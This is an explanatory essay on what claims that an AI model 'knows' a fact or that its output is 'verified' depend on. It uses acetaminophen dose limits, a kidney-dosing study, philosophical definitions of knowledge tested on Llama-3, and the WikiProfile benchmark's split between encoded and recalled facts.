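# What it takes to say that an AI system "knows" something or that its output is "verified"

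## What a claim of knowledge or verification says

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People who test, sell or write about these models often say that a model "knows" something, or that someone has "verified" its output. Each claim rests on a test, and whether the claim is true can depend on details of the test that the speaker leaves out.

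Whether a model "knows the maximum daily dose" of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol, depends on which product, country and year the question is about. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives a limit of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for adults and children 12 and over on its consumer page *Acetaminophen*. The limit on the American bottle of Extra Strength Tylenol is lower, at 3,000 mg, according to GoodRx's *Are You Taking Too Much Tylenol Without Knowing It?*. Johnson & Johnson cut that limit from eight pills a day to six in 2011 to lower the risk of overdose, as NEJM Clinician (2011) reported. In Canada the limit for Extra Strength is 4,000 mg, and Tylenol's *Pain Relief Dosing Directions for Adults* warns customers that the two countries differ. A model that answers "4,000 mg" is therefore right about the drug in general and the Canadian bottle, but wrong about the American one.

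The wording of the question matters too. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but fills in Hamburg when a longer sentence asks for the same fact. A tester who tried only one of those sentences would report that the model knows the capital or that it doesn't, depending on which they tried.

A claim that a model knows something also depends on how often the model has to be right. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for a hard medical problem, choosing antibiotic doses for critically ill patients with failing kidneys. Six investigators put three written cases to the free versions of six systems between July and September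 2025. Each investigator also put the cases to one system three times, opening a new browser session each time. Three tries give three pairs of answers to compare. On average, OpenEvidence, a system for clinicians, gave identical recommendations in 2.25 of the three pairs, ChatGPT in 0.5 and Claude in 0.25.

Those were free models of mid-2025, on questions where specialists themselves often give a range, and the limit on a box of painkillers is a much easier matter. *AI in respiratory care* found steadier results with six models, among them the newer Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered 60 two-option questions a day for a week, and the weekly totals ran from 376 to 408 correct out of 420, with no trend from day to day. (A steady total can still hide different mistakes on different days, so it does not show that any single answer is stable.)

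Suppose a model gives the correct dose in eight of ten tries. The same model counts as knowing the dose if the tester requires one correct answer or a majority, but not if the tester requires ten out of ten.

### Knowledge, belief and luck

Philosophers call the kind of knowledge at issue here propositional knowledge, which means knowing that something is the case. They distinguish it from knowing a person or a city, and usually from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) also counts "knows who" and "knows whether" as propositional, because knowing these things means knowing the proposition that answers the question. For example, to know the maximum dose is to know that it is a particular amount.

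"Knows" implies truth, but "believes" does not. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one, though somebody might believe it. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued that "knows" does not strictly require truth, since people say that spectators "knew" the home team would lose even when it came back and won. Most other philosophers consider such talk exaggeration.

"The model believes the limit is 4,000 mg" is a statement only about the model, but "the model knows the limit is 4,000 mg" is also about the drug, so a tester has to check the limit independently of the model. The second statement can become false even if the model doesn't change. For example, anyone who learned the American Extra Strength limit before the autumn of 2011 and never checked it again knew the limit until the label changed, and was wrong about it afterward.

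Knowledge requires more than truth, however. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers who say that a lucky guess is not knowledge. The usual remedy is to require justification, meaning adequate support for the belief, but a justified belief can still be true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described travellers who see a mirage, walk to it, and happen to find real water under a rock. They had a reason to believe there was water, but were merely lucky that the belief was true. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) argued against defining knowledge as justified true belief, and nearly all epistemologists now accept that counterexamples like this one refute that definition. Fierro and colleagues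 work with five rival definitions, which differ over what knowledge requires besides truth.

A model can answer a test question correctly by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses blindly will be right one time in four, and right three times in a row one time in 64. Repeating the question helps less than that figure suggests, because a model with a fixed preference for option C will be right every time if C is the answer. The tester has to shuffle the options or change the wording to find out whether the model was just lucky.

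Asking a wider spread of questions also helps to rule out luck, as a case published by the philosopher Colin Radford in 1966 shows. Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing, yet he correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because a run of correct answers like that means he once learned the material and never forgot it. Some philosophers reply that Albert is too unsure of his answer to know it. Both sides can agree that the run of correct answers is evidence against luck, whereas one correct date would have been very little evidence.

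"Knows" may also have a looser sense. If a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural reply is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this lightweight knowledge and reports a dispute over whether it is a real sense of "knows" or only loose talk. Much research on language models has used a similar standard. In the common fill-in-the-blank method, as Fierro and colleagues describe it, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes at least one wording of a sentence about it. This standard is usable as long as nobody mistakes it for a stronger one.

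### Verification and validation

"Verified" has a settled meaning in engineering. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, adopts the definition from ISO 9000:2015, the international standard for quality management terms, which is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The evidence may come from an inspection, a calculation done another way or a review of documents. Electropedia's *validation* (2024) defines the companion term as confirmation, also by objective evidence, that a system meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". Verification gives confidence that the system was built correctly, while validation gives confidence that it was the correct system to build. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some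 of its definitions, but NIST, the US standards institute, still uses the 2015 definition of validation in its framework for managing AI risk.

An output can pass verification and still be unfit for the person who reads it, because the requirement it was checked against may not suit that person's use. Suppose a program checks a model's answer against the FDA's general limit for acetaminophen. The answer, "4,000 mg", matches the FDA's figure, so it is verified. But the reader may have an American bottle of Extra Strength Tylenol, for which the limit is 3,000 mg, or may have liver disease, in which case the FDA advises asking a health professional before taking the drug at all.

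What a claim of verification means therefore depends heavily on the specification, which states what an output must satisfy to be correct. For example, Hambrick and colleagues collected an answer from Claude about dosing the antibiotic meropenem for a ten-kilogram toddler on a machine that does the work of the kidneys. Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear fluid, about 1,390 millilitres an hour. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it got there, and equated this with 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, which is ten times the correct conversion. The answer passes if the specification covers only the clearance calculation, but fails if it covers every unit conversion. With the conversion corrected, the answer would pass both specifications, though the dose would still be at most half of the 80 to 120 mg per kilogram per day that the investigators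 took from the literature. Hambrick and colleagues worry that a hurried reader would see the equations and trust the dose.

A claim that a model "knows" something is about the model, so it covers answers the model has yet to give. "Verified" usually describes a particular output that already exists, and the next output needs its own check.

### The parts of a claim

When spelled out in full, a claim that a model knows something has seven parts, and a claim that an output is verified has two more. The table uses the American Extra Strength bottle as its example.

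| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which model, and when the tester had access to it | A named version of a chatbot, on a stated date |
| Content | Which proposition the claim is about | The US label limit for Extra Strength Tylenol is 3,000 mg in 24 hours |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, sampling and reasoning time that the tester used | Several wordings, repeated, with no web search |
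| Criterion | Which answers count as right | "3,000 mg" or "six 500 mg pills"; a refusal counts as wrong |
| Pass mark | The score above which the claim holds | A share of correct answers, fixed before the test |
| Evidence | What the tester recorded | Every answer, failures included |
| Context of use | The task, users, inputs and safeguards | Adults at home, with no pharmacist to ask |
| Specification (for "verified") | What the output must satisfy | The answer matches the current US label for that product |
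| Checker (for "verified") | Whatever compares the output with the specification | A program that looks up the label, or a pharmacist who reads it |

Testers cannot always report which version of a system they tested. The versions of Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence used in the kidney study were not disclosed, so anyone who repeats the study may be testing different software. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when they are being tested, recommends that evaluators set thresholds in advance and report the version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the tools and any cases they excluded. These steps are meant to guard against unannounced updates and selective reporting.

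How testers elicit a model's performance can matter more than which model they test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do applies to only one testing configuration unless it explains how the testers got the model to perform. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which differences in elicitation changed results on certain multi-step tasks with tools much more than differences between model versions did. Elicitation has less room to affect the answer to a question about a dose, though the Berlin and Hamburg example suggests that it can have some effect.

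In the kidney study, whether Claude did as well as Copilot or far worse depended entirely on the reference used to score them. Hambrick and colleagues scored the same answers against their own consensus from the literature and against Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use. Claude agreed with the consensus 69.3 per cent of the time and with Lexicomp 27.7 per cent, while Copilot scored 69.3 per cent on both. The investigators also scored only a system's first answer, although some systems revised theirs when asked to explain it, and they counted a missing recommendation as a disagreement. Another team could reasonably have decided otherwise on each point.

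All of these choices together make up an operational definition, which states the procedure and the result that count as the thing being present. Testers need one because knowledge is a construct, an abstract property that they have to infer from what they can observe. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. From that measurement, one might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, a short step that further testing can check directly. It is a very long step to conclude that the system reasons about mathematics as well as human experts do. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that the further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

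In the acetaminophen example, "it answered 3,000 mg in all 20 tries with this prompt" adds little to the recorded results. "It knows the limit" also covers wordings that nobody tried, and "it knows how to dose acetaminophen" also covers children, people with liver disease and other products that contain the drug. Salaudeen and colleagues rightly point out that a weak test of a broad claim may be a good test of a narrower one, so it is often sensible to restate an overstated result more narrowly.

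### Why the wording matters

People act on claims that a system knows something or that its output is verified. Fierro and colleagues point out that we trust others partly according to what they seem to know, and a reader who hears that a model knows drug doses has a reason to stop checking them. The model's responses may give little warning. In the kidney study, the systems acknowledged uncertainty about their ability to answer in only 37 per cent of responses on average. Claude did so in all 18 of its responses and ChatGPT in none.

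Developers and officials also rely on such claims. NIST advises organisations to base deployment decisions on an assessment of the AI system in its context, which they cannot do if the claims omit that context. Developers use test scores to decide where to spend money and what to train next, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen test leads them to improve the score and little else. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses systemic risk, and developers of models classed as posing such risk have considerably heavier obligations.

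Who bears the burden of proof is a separate policy question. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. A developer who replaces the model behind a product would then have to show that claims about what the old model knew also hold for the new one.

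## Philosophical definitions of knowledge turned into tests

Researchers have often tested what language models know without first choosing a definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues instead took five definitions from philosophy, rewrote each as a condition that a model could meet or fail, and suggested how to test for it.

### Five conditions

Four of the five conditions involve belief, which Fierro and colleagues define as high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison is necessary because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. The test is therefore whether the model gives Berlin a higher probability than Hamburg. In this section, a model "believes" something only in this comparative sense.

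**Coherent true belief.** The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is simply true belief. He excluded lucky guesses because he held that a belief exists only within a system of related beliefs, so a guess is not a belief. In the version for models, the statement has to be true, and the model has to believe it, believe everything that follows logically from it, and believe nothing that implies it is false. A tester would ask about the statement, then about its consequences, and look for contradictions.

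Under the **justified true belief** definition, a model knows a statement if the statement is true, the model believes it, and there is some justification for the belief. To check for justification, the tester either traces the belief to a training document that plainly states the fact, or has the model reason step by step and checks the steps.

**Knowledge as a primitive.** Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge cannot be broken down into parts such as belief and justification. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to AI by saying that a model knows a statement if the statement is in its "knowledge bank". On the crudest reading, the bank is the whole model, so the model counts as knowing every statement it outputs. A better reading would need a separate component that stores knowledge, and they knew of nobody who had found one. They advise testers to use other definitions.

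**Belief from intellectual virtue.** Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that comes from acts of intellectual virtue, which aim at the truth and reach it because they aim at it. For a model to know something by this definition, its belief must be true and have a cause "motivated only by truthfulness". One suggested test traces an answer to its training data, then uses a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable data.

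**Belief that supports correct predictions.** Fierro and colleagues attribute this definition to J. L. Austin. It resembles coherent true belief, but the model only has to get the relevant consequences right, and only most of the time, with 95 per cent mentioned as a possible threshold. Researchers already run such tests after editing a model's stored facts. For example, if they change the football club that Lionel Messi plays for, they check whether the model also changes his league and the country where he lives.

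### The platypus example

Fierro and colleagues tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the statement "Platypuses are mammals". They generated one answer to each question by always taking the model's most likely next word.

The model's answers were, correctly, that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, as mammals do, and that they lay eggs. But its answer to "Do mammals lay eggs?" was no. Together, the two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals. This contradicts the first answer, so the model fails the test for coherent true belief.

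It passes the test for justified true belief. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model defined mammals as warm-blooded animals that have hair or fur and produce milk, listed how platypuses fit that definition, and concluded that they are unusual mammals. It also passes the test for correct predictions, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so rarely leads to a wrong answer. Fierro and colleagues did not apply the other two definitions to the example.

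Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one reads a short answer. "Mammals do not lay eggs" may mean that no mammal does, or it may be a generalisation that allows exceptions, as when people say that birds fly but know that penguins do not. In its step-by-step explanation, the model stated that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. But when the researchers asked what a mammal is, it listed live birth as a key characteristic, which supports the stricter reading. Asking "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have helped to settle which reading was right.

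The model's pass for justification is also questionable. Fierro and colleagues say that the reasoning steps must be verified, but the model's explanation falsely claims that a platypus's fur is "not very visible" and that some reptiles have a venomous spur on the hind leg. The conclusion doesn't rely on either claim, so whether the model passes depends on whether every step must be correct or only the steps that support the conclusion.

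### Which definitions experts accept

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated a short statement of each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
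|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a primitive | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Intellectual virtue did best overall, although it is one of the hardest of the five definitions to test. Philosophers mostly rejected the predictions definition, which is close to how researchers evaluate models in practice. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists, and they rated brief paraphrases of the definitions. The paraphrase of true belief left out the coherence requirement, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the predictions statement misled some people.

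### How much coherence to require

No person could meet the full condition for coherent belief, because anyone who believes the basic rules of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of. Philosophers usually debate the much weaker principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, can come to know the other.

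The ban on contradictions causes a further problem. In the platypus example, the researchers joined two of the model's answers into one belief, that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. If testers may join beliefs this way, a model that contradicts itself once knows nothing, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. Llama-3 would then not know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because of what it said about mammals, and no person with inconsistent beliefs would know anything either.

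Testing only the relevant consequences and allowing some errors avoids both problems, but the tester then has to decide which consequences are relevant and how many errors to allow. Fierro and colleagues leave both questions largely open.

The form of the question can also change the result. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested for a looser kind of coherence, taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine held that people who meet a surprising observation keep their core beliefs, such as general scientific facts, and give up something less central. Kim and Thorne gave models 1,709 invented observations that conflicted with general facts, such as a young amphibian living on land instead of in water. Google's Flan-T5-XXL kept the general fact and attributed the observation to special circumstances 83.1 per cent of the time when asked for the best explanation. It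 kept the general fact only 7.1 per cent of the time when asked which of two statements to revise.

These are old models, and the second task may have confused them because one of the two statements was a denial that anything unusual had happened. Even so, using only one of the tasks would have led a tester to the opposite conclusion from using only the other.

### Explanations and luck

A model can give a good explanation for an answer that it reached in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for people, between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of them. In its example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous on the basis of a black cat crossing the street. Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires the belief to rest on the good reasons.

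Llama-3's explanation shows at most that it could produce reasons. It answered "yes" to a separate question that did not ask for reasons, and the test does not show whether that answer depended on the steps in the explanation. A tester could check for this by inserting a false step and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

Even reasons that do lead to the answer may not be enough for knowledge, as Dharmottara's mirage and Gettier's counterexamples show. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition since 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any succeeds.

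Language models can produce similar cases. Suppose a user asks for the FDA's general limit for acetaminophen, and the model takes the figure from the label of a Canadian bottle of Extra Strength Tylenol. The model can cite a real label, but its answer, 4,000 mg, is correct only because the two limits happen to be the same. A tester who checked the figure and confirmed that the label exists would pass the answer.

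Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the usual design of AI agents, which are models that use software tools, invites such cases. In their example, an agent calls a "risk expert" tool that is only another language model. The second model guesses that the risk is high, and the software records the guess as it would record a database search result. If the guess is true, the agent has a true statement that appears well supported but has no proper connection to the facts. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend that developers label each tool according to whether it observes the world, calculates from observations or generates statements, and never count generated statements as observations. Their argument is about design and includes no measurements, so it does not show how often this happens. Their rule may also be too strict, because a second model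 with a good record on similar questions would provide some evidence.

The virtue definition is meant to exclude luck. Zagzebski describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man. Somebody then secretly swaps him with the guilty man, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge acted well, but the outcome was right only because of the swap. Fierro and colleagues admit that how to test a model for virtue is an open question. It is unclear what it would mean for a program's answer to be "motivated only by truthfulness", or what evidence would show it.

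Ernest Sosa's version of the virtue theory looks easier to use because it replaces motives with skill. Sosa compares knowledge to an archer's shot that hits the target because the archer is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the archer has hit the target by luck. Testers can look for some kinds of luck in a model's answers. Fierro and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues, who discarded facts that a model got right even when critical parts of the question were missing. This removes some guesses, but not all.

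### What Nozick, Williamson and Austin held

Fierro and colleagues attribute three of their definitions to philosophers whose actual views were different. The misattribution doesn't by itself make the definitions less useful, but the philosophers' own views suggest better tests.

Their clearest error is to credit Robert Nozick with the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, used a case like Gettier's to reject that view. He instead required that someone who knows a statement would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. He called this tracking the truth, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents it as a way of avoiding Gettier's problem. The model that read the Canadian label fails the first requirement, because it would still have answered 4,000 mg if the FDA had set a lower limit.

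Nozick's requirements suggest changing the facts, or whatever the model uses to find them, and seeing whether the answer changes too. This is easier when a model can check its work than when it answers from memory. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), which uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, contrasts a model that makes up a plausible citation from patterns in text with one that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the code. Only the second model gets evidence of its mistake from outside itself.

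Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's first requirement as a condition on all knowledge, mainly because it implies that people can know they have hands but cannot know they are not handless victims of a deceiving demon. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it hardly matters when testing whether a model's answer would change with the label on a bottle.

Fierro and colleagues describe Williamson as a relativist for whom truth depends on the agent, and their condition for knowledge as a primitive does not require truth. But the paper they cite, Williamson's *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view*, criticises relativism about truth, and Williamson writes elsewhere that "one knows p only if p is true". So the philosophers who rejected the survey's version were not rejecting Williamson's. Williamson denies that knowledge has components, so his theory does not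 give testers a complete checklist. He does accept that a known belief must be safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. Testers can get some evidence of safety by asking close variants of a question, because a model that gets those wrong could easily have been wrong about the original.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), Austin denied that knowing is a superior grade of believing and compared saying "I know" to giving one's word. On this account, he did not define knowledge as belief that works out over time. The line that Fierro and colleagues quote from him, which says that belief in other people is essential to communication, is about trust between speakers.

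Austin also held that someone who claims to know that a bird is a goldfinch must be able to rule out other birds that might be mistaken for it, but does not normally have to show that it isn't stuffed. This standard would help a tester decide which consequences are relevant. A tester who wants to know whether a model knows the American limit for Extra Strength Tylenol should check that it doesn't confuse this with the Canadian limit, the FDA's general limit or the American limit before 2011. The tester can ignore far-fetched possibilities unless there is a specific reason to raise them.

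### Whether models can know anything

In the survey, 54 per cent of philosophers said that language models do not have knowledge now, and 11 per cent said that they do. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent saying yes. Asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24 per cent of philosophers said yes and 33 per cent said no. Among computer scientists, 55 per cent said yes and 21 per cent said no. The others were undecided or rejected the question in some way.

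Most of the computer scientists thought models have the potential to know in some sense, but across the two groups, fewer than four in ten respondents said yes. Fierro and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that most scholars hold the view. The answers date from 2024 or earlier, and opinions may have changed as models improved.

One argument that models lack knowledge is that they store and pass on what people know without knowing it themselves, much as an encyclopedia does. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts how a person arrives at statements about the world with how a model trained on existing content does. On the encyclopedia view, only the people who wrote that content had the knowledge. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also holds that models lack beliefs and do not have knowledge in the way humans do.

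*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument for the other side. Models can say what the capital of France is, so it is natural to say that they know it. Knowing involves believing, so models have beliefs. But the argument also works in reverse, because anyone who is sure that models have no beliefs can conclude that they know nothing. (Radford would have accepted neither version, since he thought that Albert knew the date of the queen's death without believing it.)

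The dispute is therefore largely about what makes an internal state a belief. *Are language models rational?* points out that imagining also represents the world, so representing the world is not enough to make a state a belief. A false belief is a mistake, but someone who imagines that Lyon is the capital of France has not made one. Whether any state inside a model is subject to this standard is a separate question from whether the model's answers are accurate.

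The comparison with an encyclopedia is weaker for models that use tools. A model that tests and corrects its own program may arrive at a result that was in none of its training documents. It is then doing more than passing on what somebody wrote, though this doesn't show that it has beliefs.

Evaluators can do much of their work without settling the dispute. *The Polite Liar* recommends judging a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing mental states to the model. If a model with no access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whether or not the model believes it. The philosopher Edward Craig suggested that people have a concept of knowledge in order to identify reliable informants. This is a more general reason to focus on reliability, since a model can be a reliable or unreliable source whether or not it has mental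 states.

An evaluator can therefore define "knows" by a test that leaves belief out. A hospital deciding whether staff may rely on a model for drug doses needs the result of such a test more than it needs a theory of belief. But the result cannot support conclusions about the model's beliefs or intentions. If a model that "knows" the dose limit in this sense gives a patient the wrong figure, it does not follow that the model lied.

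## Testing knowledge by asking questions

The easiest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it one question and check the reply. Testers can do this even when the developer keeps the model's internal states private. But the result can depend on the question's wording, as the Berlin and Hamburg example showed, and on which part of the fact the question asks for. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot say which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

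Chance affects the results too. If a model answers a question correctly on 60 per cent of tries, two testers who each ask once will get opposite results 48 per cent of the time. A model may also guess from clues in the question. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) reports that one model said Marie-Françoise Plissart was French, though she is Belgian. The model could have guessed from her name, and the same kind of guess would be right about most people with French names.

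A fixed list of questions also misses every fact that nobody thought to ask about, a problem Giordano and Razniewski call availability bias. A model may know a great deal that the list leaves out, and a high score does not show that its knowledge is broad.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion account for the effects of wording and luck by asking several questions about each fact and having the model answer each one several times. They wanted to separate two causes of error that an ordinary score doesn't distinguish. The model may never have stored the fact, which they compare to an empty shelf, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to find it, which they compare to lost keys. A developer might fix the first problem with a larger model or more training data, and the second by changing later training or having the model reason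 more when it answers.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, takes its facts from Wikipedia, because developers are likely to have trained their models on it. One article says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money along with the bassist Bobby Paterson. For each such fact, the researchers had a model write ten tasks:

- Two priming tasks give the model the text of the article up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model has to continue the text. In the other, it has to answer a question about who the bassist was.
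- Four questions come without the article. Two are direct questions, which name the band and ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other is more conversational.
- Four more tasks are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

The model gets eight tries at each task. A second model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or "other", a label that includes refusals. The grade for a question q is the share of correct replies among those marked correct or incorrect:

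g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

For instance, three correct replies, one incorrect reply and four refusals give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75.

A model **encodes** a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two priming tasks. It **knows** the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on every one of the four questions. If E stands for the set of priming tasks and Q for the set of questions, the two rules are:

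encodes: ∃ q ∈ E, g(q) > 0.5

knows: ∀ q ∈ Q, g(q) > 0.5

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∀ means "for every". Calderon and colleagues chose different rules for storing a fact and knowing it. Reproducing a fact once, in a familiar context, is enough to show that the model has stored it, but they hold that knowledge should not depend on how the question is phrased or whether it is reversed.

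They asked the four questions both with and without thinking, the intermediate reasoning a model produces before its final answer. They always ran the priming tasks without thinking, so a model could not work out the missing name from other facts. Together, the tests sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
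|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When a model passes with thinking but the priming tasks do not detect that it has encoded the fact, it may have worked the answer out or made an educated guess. The tasks may also have missed a fact the model had stored.

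### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model eight tries at each of the four questions about Bobby Paterson. The model is right 8, 7, 5 and 3 times, and all its other replies are wrong. Whether it knows the fact depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Does the model know? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half correct on the first question | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| More than half correct on average | 23 of 32, or 72% | Yes |
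| More than half correct on every question | Only 3 of 8 on the fourth question | No |
| No errors | 9 errors in 32 tries | No |

If a tester reported only the average, users would not learn that the system would probably answer the fourth question wrongly. A user who asked each of the four questions once would get four correct answers only about 21 per cent of the time (1 × 7/8 × 5/8 × 3/8).

How refusals are counted can also change the result for a single fact. Suppose the model had declined to answer on three of its five failed tries at the fourth question. Leaving out those refusals, the grade would be 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6, and the model would know the fact by Calderon and colleagues' rule, although it gave no more correct answers than before. Fewer than 5 per cent of replies in their study fell outside "correct" and "incorrect", so this choice has little effect on their totals.

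Eight tries are also too few to classify many individual facts reliably. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time on each of the four questions would pass the every-question rule in only 79 per cent of tests. One that is right 60 per cent of the time would pass in only 12 per cent, even though its true success rate is above half on every question. Calderon and colleagues justify eight tries by showing that the share of facts with a grade above 0.5 on a task, measured across thousands of facts, is then stable to within half a percentage point. Their study is therefore much better evidence that GPT-5 knows about 62 per cent of the facts in WikiProfile than that it knows any particular fact, such as who played bass in Love and Money.

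### What thirteen models could recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on WikiProfile, which contains 2,150 facts, and collected more than four million replies. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they could not recall some of the facts they had encoded, and these made up 26 to 34 per cent of all the facts. With thinking, that share fell to 11 or 12 per cent.

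Newer models have since overtaken these, so the percentages do not describe the best models of late 2026. The gap between encoding and knowing matters more here, and part of it comes from the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but all four questions to know it. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each task or question, it would encode 96 per cent of facts but know only 41 per cent, even if all were equally difficult. Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact is likely to pass the others. The definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded.

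The pattern of failures is stronger evidence that models have trouble recalling facts they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones without thinking and 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that models get obscure facts wrong because they never stored those facts.

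Reverse questions were harder as well. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. But on the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link between the two names in both directions. This does not quite follow, because a model given "Love and Money" among four options can go from each band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned. The result does show that the models had stored something they could not produce when asked the reverse question without options.

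Across 104 comparisons between the Wikipedia-like and conversational questions, the researchers found that wording had no significant effect. But they compared only the overall share of facts that a model passed with each wording. A model could pass 70 per cent of facts with each wording, but a different 70 per cent, so a tester who cares about one particular fact should still vary the wording.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger does not necessarily improve its access to what it has stored. They point out that as the Gemma 3 models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 per cent of facts, while recall failures become more common. But recall failures can become more common simply because the larger models have stored more facts that they can fail to recall. Access improved a great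 deal when measured as the share of encoded facts that a model recalled without thinking, which rose from about 6 per cent in the smallest Gemma model to about 47 per cent in the largest.

The results are fairly robust to changes in method. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to as high as 0.99 left encoding nearly complete in the strongest models and made recall failures a larger share of the errors. When the researchers had GPT-5 mark 4,160 of the replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked, the two models' marks matched on 98.2 per cent. The two models may share mistakes, but the researchers checked the most suspicious facts by hand and removed 43 of them.

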